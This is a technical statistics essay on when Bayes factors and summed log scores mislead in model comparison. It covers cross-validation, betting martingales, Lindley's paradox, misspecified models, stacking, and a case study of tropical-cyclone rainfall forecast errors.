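Gneiting and Raftery report Dawid's result that the ratio of the BIC score to the log marginal likelihood tends to 1 as n grows. But the difference between them need not tend to zero, and the Bayes factor depends on differences. If the learning model's prior were uniform between 0.7 and 0.9 instead of between 0 and 1, its density there would be five times as high. With a true probability of 0.8, this would raise the log marginal likelihood by about log 5 = 1.61 nats in a long record, without changing BIC. After 10,000 days, the BIC score and the log marginal likelihood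 are both around −5,000, so their ratio is very close to 1, but the narrower prior has changed the Bayes factor by a factor of about five.

Dawid proved the same kind of link for one-step-ahead forecasts that use the best-fitting parameters from the earlier data instead of averaging over parameter uncertainty. Such forecasts can score minus infinity when the record is short. For example, if it rains on the first day, the best-fitting probability of rain is 1, so the forecast gives a dry second day probability 0.

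### Data order and cross-validation

Many data sets have no natural order, so a total score that depends on the order of the data is a poor basis for comparing models. The total log score doesn't depend on it. Suppose two days out of three are rainy. The learning model gives the three outcomes a joint probability of 1/12 whichever day is dry, so its total log score is always log(1/12). But the total of its one-step-ahead Brier scores is −0.924 if the dry day comes last and −0.944 if it comes first or second.

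Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log score is the only score in a certain family whose one-step-ahead values add up to the score of the whole data set taken at once, for every prior and every set of parameter values. In this family, a loss l(θ, y) measures how badly the parameter value θ fits the observation y. After each observation, the model multiplies the weight on each θ by exp(−wl), where the constant w sets the speed of learning. The score for the next observation is the logarithm of the average of g(l) over the current weights, where g can be any continuous decreasing function.

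The proof begins with a prior that puts all its weight on a single θ. Data cannot change this prior, so g must satisfy g(l₁) g(l₂) = g(l₁ + l₂) for any two losses. Only an exponential function, g(l) = exp(−λl), satisfies this. With two possible values of θ, updating uses w and scoring uses λ, and the totals agree for all losses only if λ = w or the score is constant. Conversely, if λ = w, each one-step-ahead score is the logarithm of a ratio of successive averages, and the intermediate averages cancel in the sum. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the loss is −log p(y | θ) and w is 1, so the result is the log score.

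The theorem covers only scores that are the logarithm of such an average, so it does not rule out every other kind of score. It also gives no reason to prefer the log score when the data have a real order and the evaluator wants the score to respect that order.

Their other result connects the marginal likelihood to cross-validation. For each size k, leave out every possible set of k observations, predict each left-out observation separately from the n − k that remain, and average the log scores. The sum of these averages over all sizes from 1 to n is exactly the log marginal likelihood. For the three days, the averages are:

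| Days left out | Days used for prediction | Average log score per left-out day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.868 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.924 |
| Sum | | −2.485 |

The sum is log(1/12), as it should be.

The proof uses the same shuffling argument as Gneiting and Raftery's cross-validation with random subsets. Averaging the i-th one-step-ahead score over all orders of the data gives the cross-validation score with n − i + 1 observations left out.

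The marginal likelihood gives all n averages equal weight, including those based on almost no data. Fong and Holmes note that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data, which makes the total sensitive to the prior. They propose dropping the terms that leave out more than a chosen share of the data, such as 50% or 90%. By the held-out identity, the sum of the remaining terms equals the average joint log score over all held-out sets of the largest size allowed.

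### Betting against the rival

The Bayes factor can also be interpreted without prior odds. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) describes it as the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a forecast.

Suppose the gambler trusts A and can bet at prices set by B. Before each observation, the gambler stakes everything on a ticket that pays p(yₜ | A)/p(yₜ | B) dollars for each dollar staked, with both densities conditional on the earlier data. If A gives rain a probability of 0.7 and B gives it 0.5, the ticket pays 1.40 dollars if it rains and 0.60 if it does not. When B is right, the average payout is

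∫ [p(yₜ | A) / p(yₜ | B)] p(yₜ | B) dyₜ = ∫ p(yₜ | A) dyₜ = 1,

so the bet is fair. Because the gambler reinvests everything, the payouts multiply, and the gambler's wealth is always equal to the Bayes factor for A against B. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, add that if A is right, no other way of betting against B gives a higher expected log wealth.

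Now suppose B is right, and the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. The game is fair and the gambler can never go into debt, so the expected wealth cannot exceed the initial dollar. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars with probability q, the expected wealth is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939: the probability that the Bayes factor against a true rival ever reaches c is at most 1/c. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) describes the case c = 2, where the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most 50%.

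A's forecasts can come from a model that is still learning its parameters, because the calculation needs only a density for the next observation. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses this argument to show that the posterior odds of a model against its rival are also a martingale when the rival is true.

An evaluator can therefore check the scores after every observation and stop when the lead reaches 3 nats, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting B. According to Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Turing had already proposed a similar rule, in which the codebreaker would accept a hypothesis when its cumulative score reached one threshold and reject it when the score fell below another. An ordinary significance test does not keep the risk of a wrong rejection at its stated level if researchers repeat the test as the data arrive. Ramdas and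 colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

The bound applies to the highest value the Bayes factor ever reaches, but its current value measures the evidence. If the factor rises to 20 and later falls to 4, the data now favour A by only 4 to 1. Shafer and colleagues say that quoting the peak exaggerates the evidence.

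A significant result does not imply a large Bayes factor against the hypothesis tested. Good gives the example of an urn with 100 balls, each black or white, from which someone draws a ball 90,000 times with replacement. Suppose 45,300 draws are black. If the urn holds 50 black balls, this is two standard deviations above the expected number, and a deviation at least as large in either direction has a probability of 0.0455. A conventional test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis of 50 black balls. But under the nearest alternative on that side, 51 black balls, the expected number of black draws is 45,900, and the log score is 6 nats lower than under 50. The data therefore favour 50 black balls over 51 by a factor of about 400, and over any other number by more.

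The betting bound in this simple form also requires the rival to be a single distribution. Suppose the learning model is the rival, and the true probability of rain is 0.5. The learning model allows for this value but spreads its prior over all the others too. If it rains on exactly half the days, the Bayes factor for the fixed model reaches 20 after about 630 days and keeps growing. For the learning model, the limit of 1/20 holds only on average over rain probabilities drawn from its prior. Ramdas and colleagues describe a stricter test for such rivals, in which the gambler bets separately against every distribution the rival allows and counts only the smallest resulting fortune.

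## When do model probabilities built from log scores mislead?

A lead of 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1 if each score is the logarithm of one joint density, each prior represents what the modeller believed beforehand, and one of the models is right. Few real comparisons meet all these conditions. When one fails, the calculation still produces a probability, often one very close to 0 or 1.

### Adding scores over dependent sites

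Suppose two forecasters predict the temperature at 100 sites. Both give every site a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of sites a correlation of 0.5, but their means differ by 0.5 at every site. One of them is right. The right forecaster's expected log score is better by 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats at each site, or 12.5 nats when the marginal scores are added over all the sites. If we treated that total as a log Bayes factor, it would give odds of about 268,000 to 1 in favor of the right forecaster.

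The joint densities give a far smaller expected lead. The two forecasts share a covariance matrix Σ, so this lead is ½ dᵀΣ⁻¹d, where d is the vector of differences between their means. When all pairs have a correlation of 0.5 and all the differences are equal, multiplying d by Σ⁻¹ is the same as dividing it by 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The expected lead is then 12.5/50.5 = 0.25 nats, or odds of 1.3 to 1.

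| Scores added up | Expected lead of the right forecast, in nats | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| One joint density for all sites | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Marginal density at each site | 12.5 | 268,000 |
| Density at each site given the other 99 | 0.0025 | 1.0025 |

The correlation amounts to an error that all the sites share, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This error shifts the whole map up or down, as does the forecasters' disagreement, so adding sites hardly helps to distinguish the disagreement from the error. With 1,000 sites, the pointwise lead would be 125 nats, but the joint lead would still be 0.25 nats.

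The leave-one-out scores in the last row err in the opposite direction. The other 99 temperatures show almost exactly how far the map has moved, so the two forecasters make nearly the same prediction for the site left out.

In this example the pointwise lead is 50.5 times the joint lead on every map, so the two methods always favour the same forecaster. They favour the wrong one on 36% of maps. With the pointwise sum, the odds for the wrong forecaster exceed 20 to 1 on 33% of maps and 268,000 to 1 on 24%. A real Bayes factor would exceed 20 to 1 for the wrong forecaster at most 5% of the time.

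The remedy is to score the joint density, but the forecaster must be able to supply it. Cooper and colleagues point out that random forests and similar machine-learning methods, which are popular for spatial data, have no explicit covariance function from which to build a joint density. The result also depends on the stated correlation. If both forecasters stated 0.3 instead of 0.5, the joint lead would be 1.6 times too large. An evaluator who has only marginal forecasts can still compare average scores, using a standard error that allows for the dependence, but should not convert the total score into odds.

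The pointwise sum is a log Bayes factor if both forecasters claim that the sites are independent. But then both joint densities are wrong, and the odds between them are weak evidence about which set of means is right.

### Lindley's paradox

The marginal likelihood scores a model's prior along with the rest of the model, and a very wide prior can make a good model lose to a bad one. The standard example has n observations with variance 1 and an unknown mean μ. The null model says that μ is zero. The alternative gives μ a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The sample average then has variance 1/n under the null and τ² + 1/n under the alternative. If the average is z standard errors from zero, the log Bayes factor for the null is

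½ log(1 + nτ²) − (z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²).

The first term grows without limit as τ increases, while the second subtracts at most z²/2. A wide enough prior will therefore make the Bayes factor favour the null whatever the data. The same happens if n grows while τ and z stay fixed. With τ = 1 and z = 1.96 (borderline significance at the 5% level), the Bayes factor for the null is 1.1 with 50 observations, 10 with 5,000 and 104 with 500,000. Dennis Lindley made this conflict between significance tests and Bayes factors famous in 1957, though Mattei notes that Harold Jeffreys had already pointed it out in 1939.

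Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, shows that ordinary sample sizes and priors are enough to change which model the data favour. The first two rows below are Lovric's example, with z = 2 and n = 50:

| Prior standard deviation τ | Bayes factor for the null | Estimate of μ under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.27 ± 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.47 | 0.28 ± 0.14 |
| 100 | 96 | 0.28 ± 0.14 |

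The estimate hardly changes with the prior, so a modeller who looks only at the fitted parameters won't see that the prior affects the model probabilities. Lovric proves that for every result significant at the 5% level, some priors favour the alternative and others the null.

The reversal is small when z is 2. Bayes factors of 0.83 and 1.47 are both close to 1, and even the τ least favourable to the null gives odds of only 2.2 to 1 against it. At z = 3 and n = 50, the Bayes factor favours the null only if the prior standard deviation exceeds 12.7. The reversal is larger in Lovric's large-sample example. In a trial with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the null rises from 0.62 with τ = 0.05 to 20.7 with τ = 2.

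The one-step-ahead scores show that nearly all the loss occurs at the first observation. With τ = 100, the alternative's forecast for that observation has a standard deviation of about 100, and it scores −5.5 if the value is near zero, against −0.9 for the null. The first observation roughly locates the mean, so the width of the prior hardly affects later forecasts. Making the prior ten times wider lowers the alternative's total log score by another 2.3 nats per parameter, however much data follow.

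### A regression that prefers the wrong model

Fong and Holmes demonstrate the problem with 100 simulated observations scattered around a straight line with a slope of 0.5. They compare a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve, and vary the prior variance of every coefficient except the intercept. They also compute scores that start only after the model has trained on 10 or 50 of the observations, averaged over random choices of the training set and scaled up to 100 observations:

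| Model | Prior variance | Log marginal likelihood | After training on 10 | After training on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | any | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.21 |
| Straight line (true) | 0.1 | −155.57 | −150.39 | −149.55 |
| Straight line (true) | 1 | −156.26 | −150.77 | −149.66 |
| Straight line (true) | 10,000 | −160.81 | −150.91 | −149.68 |
| Quadratic | 0.1 | −156.12 | −150.94 | −149.81 |
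| Quadratic | 1 | −157.80 | −151.90 | −150.04 |
| Quadratic | 10,000 | −166.93 | −152.30 | −150.08 |

With a prior variance of 1, the marginal likelihood favours the straight line over the constant by 13 to 1. With a variance of 10,000, it favours the constant by 7 to 1. Making the prior standard deviation 100 times larger should lower the log marginal likelihood by about log 100 = 4.6 nats for each coefficient with this prior. It falls by 4.55 nats for the line, which has one such coefficient, and by 9.13 nats for the quadratic, which has two.

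Training on ten observations removes nearly all of this effect. The line then scores about 3 nats higher than the constant under every prior. This method is closely related to the intrinsic Bayes factor that Berger and Pericchi proposed in 1996. Their method trains on the smallest sample that turns an improper prior (one whose total area is infinite) into a usable distribution.

Training the models before scoring them also discards evidence. Without the scaling, after training on 50 observations and scoring the other 50, the line leads the constant by only 1.8 nats and the quadratic by 0.2 under the widest prior. Under the marginal likelihood with a prior variance of 1, the line led the quadratic by 1.5 nats. The more data a model trains on, the less an unnecessary coefficient harms its later forecasts, so the score gives weaker grounds for rejecting it. Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 result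 that leave-one-out cross-validation can fail to converge on the right linear model, however much data there is.

Training first also requires more computing and an arbitrary choice of how much data to train on. Fong and Holmes used a million random splits in their example, which was feasible because each score had a formula. A model that needs simulation usually has to be refitted for each split, because the common shortcut of reweighting the draws from a single fit often fails when several observations are left out together. Cooper and colleagues show that running all the fits in parallel on graphics processors can take about as long as one ordinary fit.

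### Is the prior part of the model?

Some statisticians reply that nothing has gone wrong. In the framework Mattei describes, a model first draws its parameters from the prior and then draws the data, so its predictions depend on the prior as they do on any other part of the model. A prior standard deviation of 100 gives slopes between −1 and 1 a probability of 0.8%. Someone who really believed this would have expected a very steep line, and the data are strong evidence against that belief.

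This is a correct account of what the Bayes factor measures, but it does not help a modeller who never believed in slopes of 100 and chose a wide prior because it hardly affects the estimates. Fong and Holmes doubt that a model should lose a comparison because its user was bad at specifying a prior. If the modeller can state a plausible range of slopes, the marginal likelihood under that prior is a sensible basis for comparison, and repeating the calculation with other defensible priors shows whether the result depends on the choice. If the modeller cannot state such a range, it is safer to train the model on part of the data before scoring the rest. A wide prior is harmless on a parameter that all the models share, such as the intercept in the regression above.

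### Choosing models by the Hyvärinen score

Another way to avoid the problem is to change the score. In 2015, Philip Dawid and Monica Musio proposed comparing Bayesian models by other proper scores. Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*, developed methods to compute one of these, the sum of the Hyvärinen scores of the one-step-ahead forecasts. The Hyvärinen score depends only on the slope and curvature of the log density, so an arbitrary constant in the prior cancels.

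For a normal forecast, the score tends to zero as the variance grows, so under a very wide prior the first forecast adds almost nothing to the total. Widening the prior further barely changes the total, whereas the log score keeps falling. An improper prior can also be used if scoring starts only after the data have made the posterior proper.

The Hyvärinen score is insensitive to how vague a prior is, but it also penalises vague forecasts only lightly. Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1) and two forecasters state normal densities with mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 0.7. Their expected losses, measured in excess of the loss from forecasting N(0, 1), are 0.98 and 1.08 under the Hyvärinen score, so it ranks the forecast that is ten times too wide as the better one. The log score reverses the ranking, with excess losses of 1.81 and 0.16.

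Shao and colleagues prove that, under strong conditions, their method eventually picks the model closest to the truth, as measured by the Hyvärinen score's own divergence. That model may not be the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. The proof does not cover a choice between two correct models when one is a special case of the other. In their experiments, simulation error was larger relative to the Hyvärinen score than relative to the marginal likelihood. Discrete outcomes need a modified score, and differences in Hyvärinen scores, like those in the CRPS, do not convert into odds.

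### When every model is wrong

A posterior model probability is the probability that a model is true, assuming that one of the models on the list is true. Statisticians call a comparison "M-open" if the true process is not on the list and nobody can write it down. The formula still produces probabilities in that case, and as data accumulate, the probability of the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true process usually approaches 1, even though that model is false.

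A posterior probability near 1 may mean only that a model is, as Mattei puts it, less useless than the others. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give an example in which the data follow N(3.4, 1) and the candidates are N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on through N(8, 1). The nearest candidate, N(3, 1), loses 0.08 nats per observation compared with the truth, and N(4, 1) loses 0.18. After 1,000 observations, N(3, 1) is ahead by about 100 nats and its posterior probability is practically 1. But the sample mean is then about 13 standard errors away from 3, so a simple check would reject N(3, 1).

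The posterior may not even move towards the nearest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated regressions in which the noise level varied between observations, but every model assumed it was constant. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more coefficients, which they describe as "worse and worse". They propose raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation changes the posterior less. In the 100-site example, a power of 1/50.5 would have turned the pointwise Bayes factor into the joint one. In practice, the analyst doesn't know the right power and has to estimate it from the data.

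### Equally wrong models and a fair coin

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) examines the case where two models are about equally far from the truth. For a fair coin, one model might set the probability of heads at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, with each model starting at a probability of one half. Each head multiplies the odds for the second model by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so after n tosses the log odds are 0.405 times the surplus of heads over tails.

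After n tosses, the expected surplus is zero, but its standard deviation is √n. After 1,000 tosses, the log odds have a standard deviation of 12.8 nats, and only 27% of data sets leave both models with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. After a million tosses, fewer than 1% do. In the rest, one model has a probability above 0.99, and it is each model about half the time, though the coin gives no reason to prefer either.

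If the first model's probability of heads is 0.42 instead of 0.4, and the second model's is still 0.6, the first is closer to the true value of 0.5 and its model probability eventually approaches 1. But after 1,000 tosses its expected lead in log score is only 7.4 nats, with a standard deviation of 11.5. In 14.8% of data sets of this size, the worse model has a model probability above 0.99, and the chance of this stays above 1% for every sample size between 36 and 11,611 tosses. If one of the models were true, a lead with the same mean would have a standard deviation of about 3.8, because its variance would be about twice the mean. The lead varies more here because the models err in opposite directions. If the two models' probabilities of heads were 0.4 and 0.42, both would err in the same direction, and the better model would win without such swings.

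Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian methods often give evolutionary trees a probability of nearly 100% even when different analyses of the same species disagree. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. In one of their simulations, the analysis wrongly assumed that all positions evolve at the same rate. With 10,000 positions, it gave the true tree a probability below 1% in 25.0% of data sets, and gave a wrong tree more than 99% in 16.6%.

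Yang and Zhu discuss the defence that this is "user error", because the user should have put the true model on the list. This is mathematically sound, and adding a model with a probability of 0.5 would solve the coin example. But it offers little help to biologists who have to publish results about evolutionary trees, where decades of work have produced elaborate models that are still wrong. Yang and Zhu consider extreme sensitivity to such errors a defect of the method.

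### Conclusive results that change with the sample

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same behaviour in published research. Their first case is Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters's model of the US economy, which many central banks use as a starting point. Smets and Wouters compared it with eight variants, each with some of its parameters fixed. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99 and the original had 0.01.

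Oelrich and colleagues then made 1,000 artificial data sets by drawing blocks of consecutive observations from the original series and joining them. Some model reached a probability above 0.99 in only 35% of these data sets, and the winner varied among five models. Joining blocks disturbs the series where they meet, so the 35% is approximate, but the evidence for a single model was clearly weaker than the original 0.99 implied. Smets and Wouters kept using the original model.

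The second case concerns brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The models gave a probability of 1.00 that the sound signal entered through one particular brain region. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the subjects, a noticeable share of the samples gave conclusive evidence for a different region, and few gave weak or inconclusive results.

To find the cause, they derived the variance of the log Bayes factor between two linear regressions. Let σ² be the error variance that both models assume and σ*² the true one. The variance is

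(σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖².

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are each model's best predictions of the true means, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² is roughly the number of coefficients that the two models do not share. The Bayes factor therefore varies most between samples when the models make very different predictions, have many coefficients they do not share, and both understate the noise.

If the two models' best predictions differ by half an error standard deviation at each of 100 observations, the first term of the variance is 25, so the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of at least 5 nats. This does little harm if one model is right, because that model's expected lead is about 12.5 nats. If both are equally wrong, the expected lead is close to zero, and either model could easily lead by 5 nats by chance. Correlated errors make the lead even more variable. In the 100-site example, where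 the means also differed by half a standard deviation, ignoring the correlation raised the variance of the lead from 25 to about 1,260.

*Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins, 2020) proposes averaging the model probabilities over many resampled data sets. Suppose the fair coin shows 516 heads in 1,000 tosses. The ordinary calculation favours 0.6 over 0.4 by more than 400,000 to 1, but averaging gives the 0.6 model a probability of about 0.84. The method requires refitting the models many times, and it is also more cautious when one of them is true. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it gives the 0.6 model a probability of about 0.97 instead of 0.9997.

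### Stacking

Prediction may not require deciding which model is true. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictive density by the model's posterior probability, so it inherits the overconfidence of those probabilities. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) warns that its predictions can be arbitrarily worse than those from other weights. When the weights are updated one observation at a time, a model's weight can also become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and it then stays at zero whatever the later data.

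Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined forecast predicts held-out data. Yao and colleagues select the weights w₁, …, w_K that maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ),

where y₋ᵢ is all the data except yᵢ, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The logarithm is outside the sum over models, so the formula scores the mixture and not its members. A model that is poor on average can still earn weight by predicting well where the others fail.

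For the fair coin, equal weights on the 0.4 and 0.6 models give a forecast of exactly 0.5. With 1,000 tosses, the stacking weight on the 0.6 model is typically within 0.08 of one half, while the posterior probabilities are usually near 0 or 1. In the example with the eight normal models, a mixture of 60% N(3, 1) and 40% N(4, 1) loses 0.011 nats per observation compared with the truth, against 0.08 for N(3, 1) alone. The mixture still loses a little because combining two normal densities with different means makes the forecast slightly too wide.

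Yao and colleagues also tested lists containing copies of the same model. With 15 observations, adding copies of N(4, 1) increased that forecast's total weight under Bayesian model averaging and made the predictions worse, but did not affect stacking. In another simulation, the list included the true regression, but model averaging failed to recover it in large samples because of the priors on the coefficients, while stacking succeeded.

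Stacking needs a reasonable amount of data. With only ten tosses of the fair coin, it puts all the weight on one model unless exactly five are heads, which happens a quarter of the time. Yao and colleagues found their fast approximation to leave-one-out scores unreliable when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. The weights are also not probabilities. A model may get zero weight only because another model makes similar predictions slightly better, so a biologist cannot use the weights to determine which tree is right.

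They offer an alternative that needs less computation, called pseudo-BMA+, which replaces log marginal likelihoods with leave-one-out scores and averages the resulting weights over resampled scores. It did better than ordinary model averaging when no model was true, but not as well as stacking. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026), a study of extreme events in several variables, calculates both stacking and pseudo-BMA+ weights. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) uses stacking instead of marginal likelihoods to combine statistical models built from descriptions in ordinary language, on the grounds that model averaging can put too much weight on a few candidates when none is true.

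A better theory might make these repairs unnecessary. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a blog post about the paper by Oelrich and colleagues, notes that statisticians are usually content with ordinary Bayesian inference for a continuous parameter, although any list of separate models can be embedded in a continuous family. For the coin, using the continuous family means estimating the probability of heads instead of choosing between 0.4 and 0.6. Yao and colleagues also prefer the larger model when it is practical to build.

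Stacking still needs independent cases when the data are spatial. If the evaluator has one map and scores it jointly, the sum over i has a single term, and the best weights give all the weight to the model with the higher score. Several well-separated blocks or years can each supply one joint score. When the models differ by many nats on every block, a model's weight is approximately the share of blocks on which it scores higher, so a dozen blocks give only a rough estimate.

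## What did the score show in a study of hurricane rainfall forecasts?

Walsh and colleagues used the log score to compare nine models of the errors in rainfall forecasts for tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes. Their study was released in 2022 and published in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2023. They chose the log score because it is proper, takes spatial dependence into account and is related to Bayes factors. The total scores are strong evidence that spatial dependence matters, but they give odds that nothing else in the study supports when they are read as Bayes factors.

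### The storms and the forecast errors

The forecasts came from the North American Mesoscale model, a US government weather model that produces a single rainfall map with no measure of uncertainty. Walsh and colleagues wanted to estimate that uncertainty from the errors in past forecasts. They compared 24 hours of forecast rain, starting around landfall, with observations that combine radar and rain gauges. The grid points were about 12 km apart, and all were on land within 700 km of the storm's approximate centre. The 47 training storms, from 2004 to 2017, had between 1,202 and 12,347 grid points each. The six test storms were Alberto, Florence, Gordon and Michael in 2018, and Barry and Dorian in 2019.

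The error at a grid point is the square root of the observed rainfall minus the square root of the forecast, with both amounts in millimetres. If the forecast is 100 mm and 144 mm falls, the error is 12 − 10 = 2, which is about one standard deviation for an average storm. A logarithmic scale had produced unrealistically high rainfall after conversion back to millimetres.

They modelled each storm's errors as a mean-zero Gaussian process with exponential covariance, variance σ² and range φ. The training data supported this choice. When they fitted the more general Matérn covariance, the smoothness averaged 0.51, close to the exponential's ½. The estimated nugget was zero for 21 storms and above 0.1 for only seven, so they left it out.

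The values of σ² and φ for a storm are unknown before it arrives. In the study's main proposal, a hierarchical model, each storm's parameters θ = (log(σ²/φ), log σ²) are drawn from a normal distribution estimated from past storms. The predictive density for a new storm's errors is their density given θ, averaged over that distribution.

To make the computation manageable, they summarized each training storm by its two fitted parameters and the uncertainty of the fit. This reduced 308,013 errors to 94 numbers.

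### Nine models

The models differ in how they choose θ for a new storm. The regional model uses a different mean for storms that make landfall on the Atlantic, Florida and Gulf coasts, while the common-mean model uses one mean for all storms. The fixed model uses nearly the same θ for every storm. The bootstrap model picks one of the 47 fitted pairs at random. The independent model has a variance but no spatial dependence. Walsh and colleagues also tried the first four models with a bias adjustment, which subtracts the average past error at each grid point.

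They scored the forecasts on 90 watersheds in seven southeastern states, each with at least 30 grid points, and added up the log scores. They also counted the watersheds in which each model had the highest score of the nine:

| Model for θ | Total log score | Watersheds won | Total with bias adjustment | Watersheds won with bias adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mean | −12,313 | 32 | −13,303 | 0 |
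| Regional means | −12,506 | 33 | −13,333 | 0 |
| Bootstrap | −12,851 | 17 | −13,470 | 2 |
| Fixed | −19,026 | 6 | −19,349 | 0 |
| Independent | −24,824 | 0 | – | – |

The independent model scores worse than the common-mean model by 12,511 nats, or 139 per watershed. A large gap is expected because joint scoring penalises models that ignore dependence. The average fitted range was 1.42, which is roughly 150 km if the distances are in degrees, as the coordinate system suggests. At that range, errors at neighbouring grid points have a correlation of about 0.92, and using one neighbour to predict each error improves the score by nearly 1 nat per grid point.

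The fixed model does badly because σ²/φ, the ratio that dominates the joint score on a dense grid, varies between storms. The standard deviation of log(σ²/φ) between storms is about 0.48, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in the ratio. If a storm's log ratio is two standard deviations above the typical value, a model fixed at the typical value loses about 0.34 nats per grid point, or 340 nats over 1,000 grid points.

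The bias adjustment lowered the score of every model that used it, by between 323 and 990 nats. The weather model may still be biased, since its average errors suggest that it forecasts too much rain along the Appalachians and too little in northeastern Florida. But the adjustment is noisy, because the average grid point had fewer than 12 training storms. If there were no bias, subtracting the average of m past errors would lower the score by about 1/(2m) nats per grid point. With 12 storms, that is over 400 nats for 10,000 grid points. A smoother adjustment, or one that shrinks uncertain averages towards zero, might have helped.

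### Coverage rates

Walsh and colleagues also checked how often the observed rainfall stayed below an upper bound, which they set at each grid point by adding the 95th or 99th percentile of the simulated errors to the forecast. They report these coverage rates for only three of the nine models:

| Model | Below the 95% bound | Below the 99% bound | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mean | 96.9% | 98.8% | −12,313 |
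| Regional means | 96.5% | 98.7% | −12,506 |
| Fixed | 95.6% | 98.0% | −19,026 |

The fixed model comes closest to the 95% target, although its log score is 6,713 nats lower than the common-mean model's. It is weaker at the 99% bound, which observed rainfall exceeded at 2% of grid points instead of 1%.

The independent model scored −24,824, but there is no coverage rate to compare with that score. Even a good coverage rate would not show that the model was adequate, because coverage at single grid points, like pointwise scoring, is unaffected by spatial dependence. The model's simulated maps would still be badly wrong about the total rain in a watershed.

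### Does a lead of 193 nats mean near certainty?

The common-mean model scores 193 nats better than the regional model. If the totals were joint log scores for the test storms, this difference would be a log Bayes factor by the held-out identity, and the odds would be about 10⁸⁴ to 1 in its favor.

In the rest of the study, the two models are hard to tell apart. The regional model did better in 33 watersheds and the common-mean model in 32. Their coverage rates differ by less than half a percentage point. All the 95% intervals for regional differences in θ include zero. On the training storms, the estimated log marginal likelihoods are −74.49 for the common mean and −75.42 for the regional means, a difference of 0.93 nats, or a Bayes factor of 2.5 in favor of the common mean.

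Even the factor of 2.5 is partly arbitrary, because the regional model has four more coefficients and Walsh and colleagues gave every coefficient a flat prior, whose height is set by convention. A height of 1 corresponds to a uniform prior over an interval of width 1. Uniform priors of width 4 would lower the regional model's log marginal likelihood by a further 4 log 4 = 5.5 nats and raise the factor to about 650.

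The published estimates also allow a rough calculation of how large the lead should be. A storm with thousands of grid points largely determines its own θ. Both models use the same density for the errors once θ is known, so their joint scores for the storm differ by approximately

log p(θ̂ | common mean) − log p(θ̂ | regional means),

where θ̂ is the storm's fitted pair of parameters. The regional means of log(σ²/φ) are within 0.14 of the common mean, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.48 between storms. With the posterior medians from the study, and the same spread around the mean in both models, the joint scores typically differ by 0.3 to 0.4 nats per storm. Even if both parameters were three standard deviations from their means, the difference would be only about 1.5 nats. Six storms like those in the training set would rarely give either model a joint lead of more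 than 2 nats.

Walsh and colleagues suggest that the common-mean model did better because it has slightly wider tails, so the score penalises it less for large errors. The difference in width must be small, since the regional means account for only about 6% of the variation between storms in log(σ²/φ). A small difference could produce a large lead only in watersheds unlike anything in the training set. The test data do include extreme errors. The largest was 16.1 inches of rain, while the widest 95% interval at any grid point extended only 6.6 inches either side of its centre.

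Dry areas may also have contributed. Where both the forecast and the observed rainfall are zero, the error is exactly zero. If this is true at all 100 grid points in a watershed, lowering log(σ²/φ) by 0.1 raises the log density by about 5 nats, and the gain has no limit. An average over simulated values of θ then depends almost entirely on the few with the lowest σ²/φ, so two nearly identical models can differ by many nats through simulation error alone.

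### Separate scores for each watershed

Walsh and colleagues do not explain, in the paper or its written supplement, how they computed the density for each watershed. Their formula for the predictive density covers a storm's whole error field. But they describe the total as a sum of the log predictive densities from the watersheds, which suggests that they averaged over θ separately for each one:

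Σ_w log ∫ p(y_w | θ) p(θ | past storms) dθ.

The joint log score for a storm with W watersheds is instead

log ∫ p(y₁, …, y_W | θ) p(θ | past storms) dθ.

The sum of watershed scores leaves out the correlation between errors on either side of a watershed boundary. It also allows each watershed its own θ, although the model has one θ for the whole storm.

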